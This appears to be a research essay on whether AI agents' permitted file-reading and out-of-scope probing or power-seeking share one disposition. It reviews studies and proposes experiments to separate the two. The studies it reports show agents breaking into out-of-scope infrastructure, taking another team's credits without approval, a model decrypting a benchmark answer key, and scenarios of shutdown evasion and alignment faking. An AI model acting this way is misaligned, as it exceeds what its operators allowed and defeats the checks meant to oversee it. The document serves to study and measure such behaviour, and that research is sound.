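Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI attributes this to persistence, which is valuable on hard problems but leads agents to try less acceptable methods as they run out of permitted ones. So if there is one disposition, it may be persistence rather than a desire for information. A persistent agent would try whatever might remove an obstacle, including reading when that works. But an agent with two dispositions would also probe more when it was stuck and had time left, so these figures don't show which hypothesis is right either.

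The agents' instructions and software made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall by more than 100 times compared with its plainer research setup. (OpenAI names ChatGPT in one part of the report and its coding product, Codex, in another.)

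A drop that large would be good evidence that reading and probing are separable if the agents had kept reading their task files as thoroughly as before. OpenAI doesn't report whether they did. Even if they did, the result would only show how the model behaves under certain instructions. Without those instructions, it might go back to probing, because a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

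### One model at sixteen points in training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), who work outside the large companies, followed related behaviour through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, by testing 16 saved versions of it. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

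Alparslan and colleagues gave every version the same 76 written scenarios, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one, the model is organising a climate conference and has to explain how it would handle sceptics who might disrupt it, including any steps humans might not notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

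| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The early rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of it came before reinforcement learning began. Some of the peak may also be chance, since the count was 35 of 76 answers at step 200, compared with 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak.

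The later fall is better supported. It continued over several versions, and the two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers. The difference between the first and final versions was statistically significant, though the p-values in the paper's abstract and main text differ slightly. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at the start and end of training, so they don't know whether its rate also rose in between.

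These results count against the claim that rewarding outcomes always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are much weaker evidence about agents that train in environments full of files and passwords. None of the scenarios measures information-seeking, and the model only had to write what it would do, in at most 1,024 tokens. A version that had learned to reason at greater length might have reached that limit before it stated its plan. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that a mathematics or coding problem gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. The fall may therefore show what happens when breaking the rules is never rewarded, which isn't the situation OpenAI describes in its own training.

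### Who takes the shortcut?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do rather than what they say they would do. It gave ten finished models seven realistic office tasks in a terminal. In one task, a cloud service is about to run over its budget. The agent can scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

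The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. About 18 of those were in versions where the rules allowed it. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 attempts to 37. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. Agents took the permitted shortcut 17 times in 210 when it was useful, but only once when it was useless. This suggests that the models sought extra money or control as a means of completing the task, and had little tendency to seek it otherwise.

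The records also show that reading the rules doesn't reliably stop an agent from breaking them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases with a model's help and confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 69 of these, the agent had, before acting, opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. In 74, it had tried the official route first.

Still, careful reading usually went with good behaviour. When the official route was open, agents completed it in 95.7% of attempts, which they could hardly have done without reading the instructions. Agents also reacted differently to the same blocked route. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

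Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. If heavy reading and taking control came from one disposition, we might expect the models that read the most to take the most shortcuts. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a study of coding agents on long projects, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the most active explorers and that Gemini 3 Pro read too little. The closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 16.7% of its attempts in *Instrumental Choices*.

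That comparison slightly favours two dispositions. It involves a handful of models on unrelated tests, and the Gemini versions differ. Claude Opus 4.6 also isn't restrained in every setting, since it decrypted a benchmark's answer key. A direct test would have to count how much each agent read and compare models before and after training, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did neither.

### Do agents want information for its own sake?

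Many agents keep looking for information after they have no more use for it. They would do this if training had made them value information for its own sake, but the details of their behavior suggest a different explanation.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a mixture of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions they recognised as unanswerable from 54.7% to 47.7%. As Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, it stopped improving on answerable questions after about seven searches and got steadily worse at unanswerable ones.

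Researchers note that rewarding only the final outcome encourages longer reasoning. A model may also keep searching because it misclassifies an unanswerable question as a hard one, rather than because it is disposed to seek more information.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question, but in some runs they made every search return text from an unrelated question. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

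An agent that wants information should abandon a search tool that returns none. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a second search tool that worked. Two of the models switched to it as soon as the first tool failed, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. The agents seem to have searched out of habit rather than because they wanted information.

Training an agent to search didn't fix this. Search-R1, which learned to search from an outcome reward, used its whole budget on 45% of the questions when its source was broken. It gave up after one or two searches on another 27%, and a longer run of failures didn't make it more likely to stop at the next step. Only Claude Sonnet 5 took the evidence into account without help, and it did so only partly. The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or any penalty for failing to answer, which makes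 the persistence somewhat more reasonable. But when Zhang and colleagues added both, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer.

Agents can also ignore information that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in agents' environments, and the agents regularly found them but ignored them. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made the agents even less likely to use unexpected finds. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the cases where coding agents hunted for published fixes and copied them, because those agents had usually decided to look for the fix, while these came across a solution they hadn't expected.

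Agents also don't always read more as they go. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of changes to the same project. They read 83.6% of the relevant code on the first turn but only 35.4% on the fifth, and wrote new code that duplicated existing code. These agents were skipping code they needed, though skipping a file can be sensible when an agent remembers it.

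There is little sign that current agents value information in itself. They search too much when they have learned to search, and too little when the task no longer prompts them to. This weakens one version of the one-disposition hypothesis, in which a general desire for information leads an agent from reading task files to looking for passwords. It doesn't weaken the other version, in which the shared disposition is to keep trying things until something works.

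### Four tests that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers could run four experiments to test whether a model's permitted reading and power-seeking come from one disposition or two. In each, they would change one condition and measure both behaviours.

| What the researchers do | If there is one disposition | If there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the answer partway through | Reading and out-of-scope probing continue or stop together | One can stop while the other continues |
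| Make looking costly | Reading and probing fall together | One can fall much more than the other |
| Train only on permitted reading, then offer permissions or computing power | The agent takes more than it did before | The agent takes no more than before |
| Penalise only out-of-scope probing | Permitted reading falls as well | Permitted reading survives |

**Does the agent stop looking once it knows the answer?** In the billing task, researchers could let the agent find the missing tax table in a permitted folder while it could still reach a locked customer database. A competent agent would finish the repair and leave the database alone.

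Researchers already have ways to identify unnecessary searches. *Search Wisely* (2025) stops an agent before a search, asks it to answer from what it already knows, and counts the search as excessive if the answer is the same as the one it would give after searching. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to stop once they know enough, for example in medical diagnosis. But as the broken search tool showed, an agent may carry on only because it is bad at stopping, so researchers would need to look at what it does next. Repeating the same search is wasteful, but opening password files after the repair is finished would suggest that the agent wants access for something else.

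**Does the agent look less when looking is penalized?** *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) multiplies the reward for success by a discount factor for each exploratory action, which is a convenient way to set a penalty. As in the earlier example with four files, a competent agent should read when the penalty is small and guess when it is large. Researchers could test whether the agent reads less as the penalty grows, and whether it also probes less.

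Researchers would have to charge the agent for both permitted reading and using the locked database. If they charged only for permitted reading, the agent might turn to the database because it was free. That would look like evidence of two separate dispositions, even if the agent was only avoiding the charge.

Stating the penalty for each call in the prompt also isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues told agents that each call deducted 0.05 from their score and a correct answer added 1, but the smaller models still waited until the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, answering almost every question regardless of what it had found. Training may work better. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a model in simulated businesses where inspections used up part of a limited budget. In one example, the original model acted after inspecting four of eight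 items, while the trained model inspected all eight and got a perfect score. In another, both found the best option, but only the trained model stopped before further inspections ruined its result. These are single examples, but they show a model learning to inspect more in one situation and less in another.

Deciding whether to search can use too many tokens. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model answered a question twice and searched only if its answers disagreed. This saved 3,451 tokens compared with always searching, but the two trial answers used 2,210, and the success rate fell by 1.87 percentage points. At one of the prices tested, the method was worse than always searching. A little unnecessary reading is therefore not a sign of a bad disposition, since an agent may sensibly read a short file rather than work out whether it needs to.

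To test whether the habit of gathering information carries over to taking permissions and computing power, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks that reward extensive permitted reading, and another on equally difficult tasks where the prompt contains everything it needs. During training, neither copy should ever succeed by going outside its scope. The researchers would then give both copies the chance to take spare servers or a colleague's permissions. If the copy trained to read took more, that would be good evidence that rewarding information-gathering strengthens power-seeking.

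How researchers present the opportunity can affect whether agents take it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents on shared systems where they were technically able to do more than their users had asked. The agents went beyond their task only when the list of possible actions included a specific opportunity to do so, and they did so more when the instructions stated a payoff. Both copies would therefore need to see the same options in the same words. The servers should also be useless for the task, like the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Otherwise the copy that had become better at its job might take them just because they help with the task.

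**Does penalising only probing also reduce reading?** To test this, researchers would continue training a model on the same tasks but penalise it whenever it probed outside its scope. They would then measure how much it read on ordinary tasks and how many of those tasks it completed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used a similar design. It trained a model on tasks, then continued training one copy for task success and another for safety, and tracked authorised work and violations separately. The test needed here would also count permitted reads.

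The researchers would also need tasks that tempt the model to probe. *ScopeBench* (2026) has 30 security exercises that an agent can't complete without leaving its scope. Depending on the model, agents left their scope in an estimated 13% to 66% of attempts. Training a model on some of these exercises and testing it on different kinds of barrier would show whether it had learned to respect limits or only to avoid particular tricks.

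If a penalty for probing eliminated it without reducing reading or success, developers would know that an agent can be trained to read without probing. They wouldn't know whether the two were separate before the penalty, because the penalty itself might have separated them. If reading also fell, the two might share a disposition, or the penalty might have been applied to reading as well. A monitor that mistakes ordinary file searches for probing would teach the agent to read less, whatever its dispositions.

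OpenAI is in a good position to run this test. It plans to extend reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its reinforcement learning, and to penalise agents that exploit weaknesses in their tools. It already measures how often its models probe out of bounds during training. If it also counted how often they read permitted files, it could see whether the new penalties reduce both behaviours.
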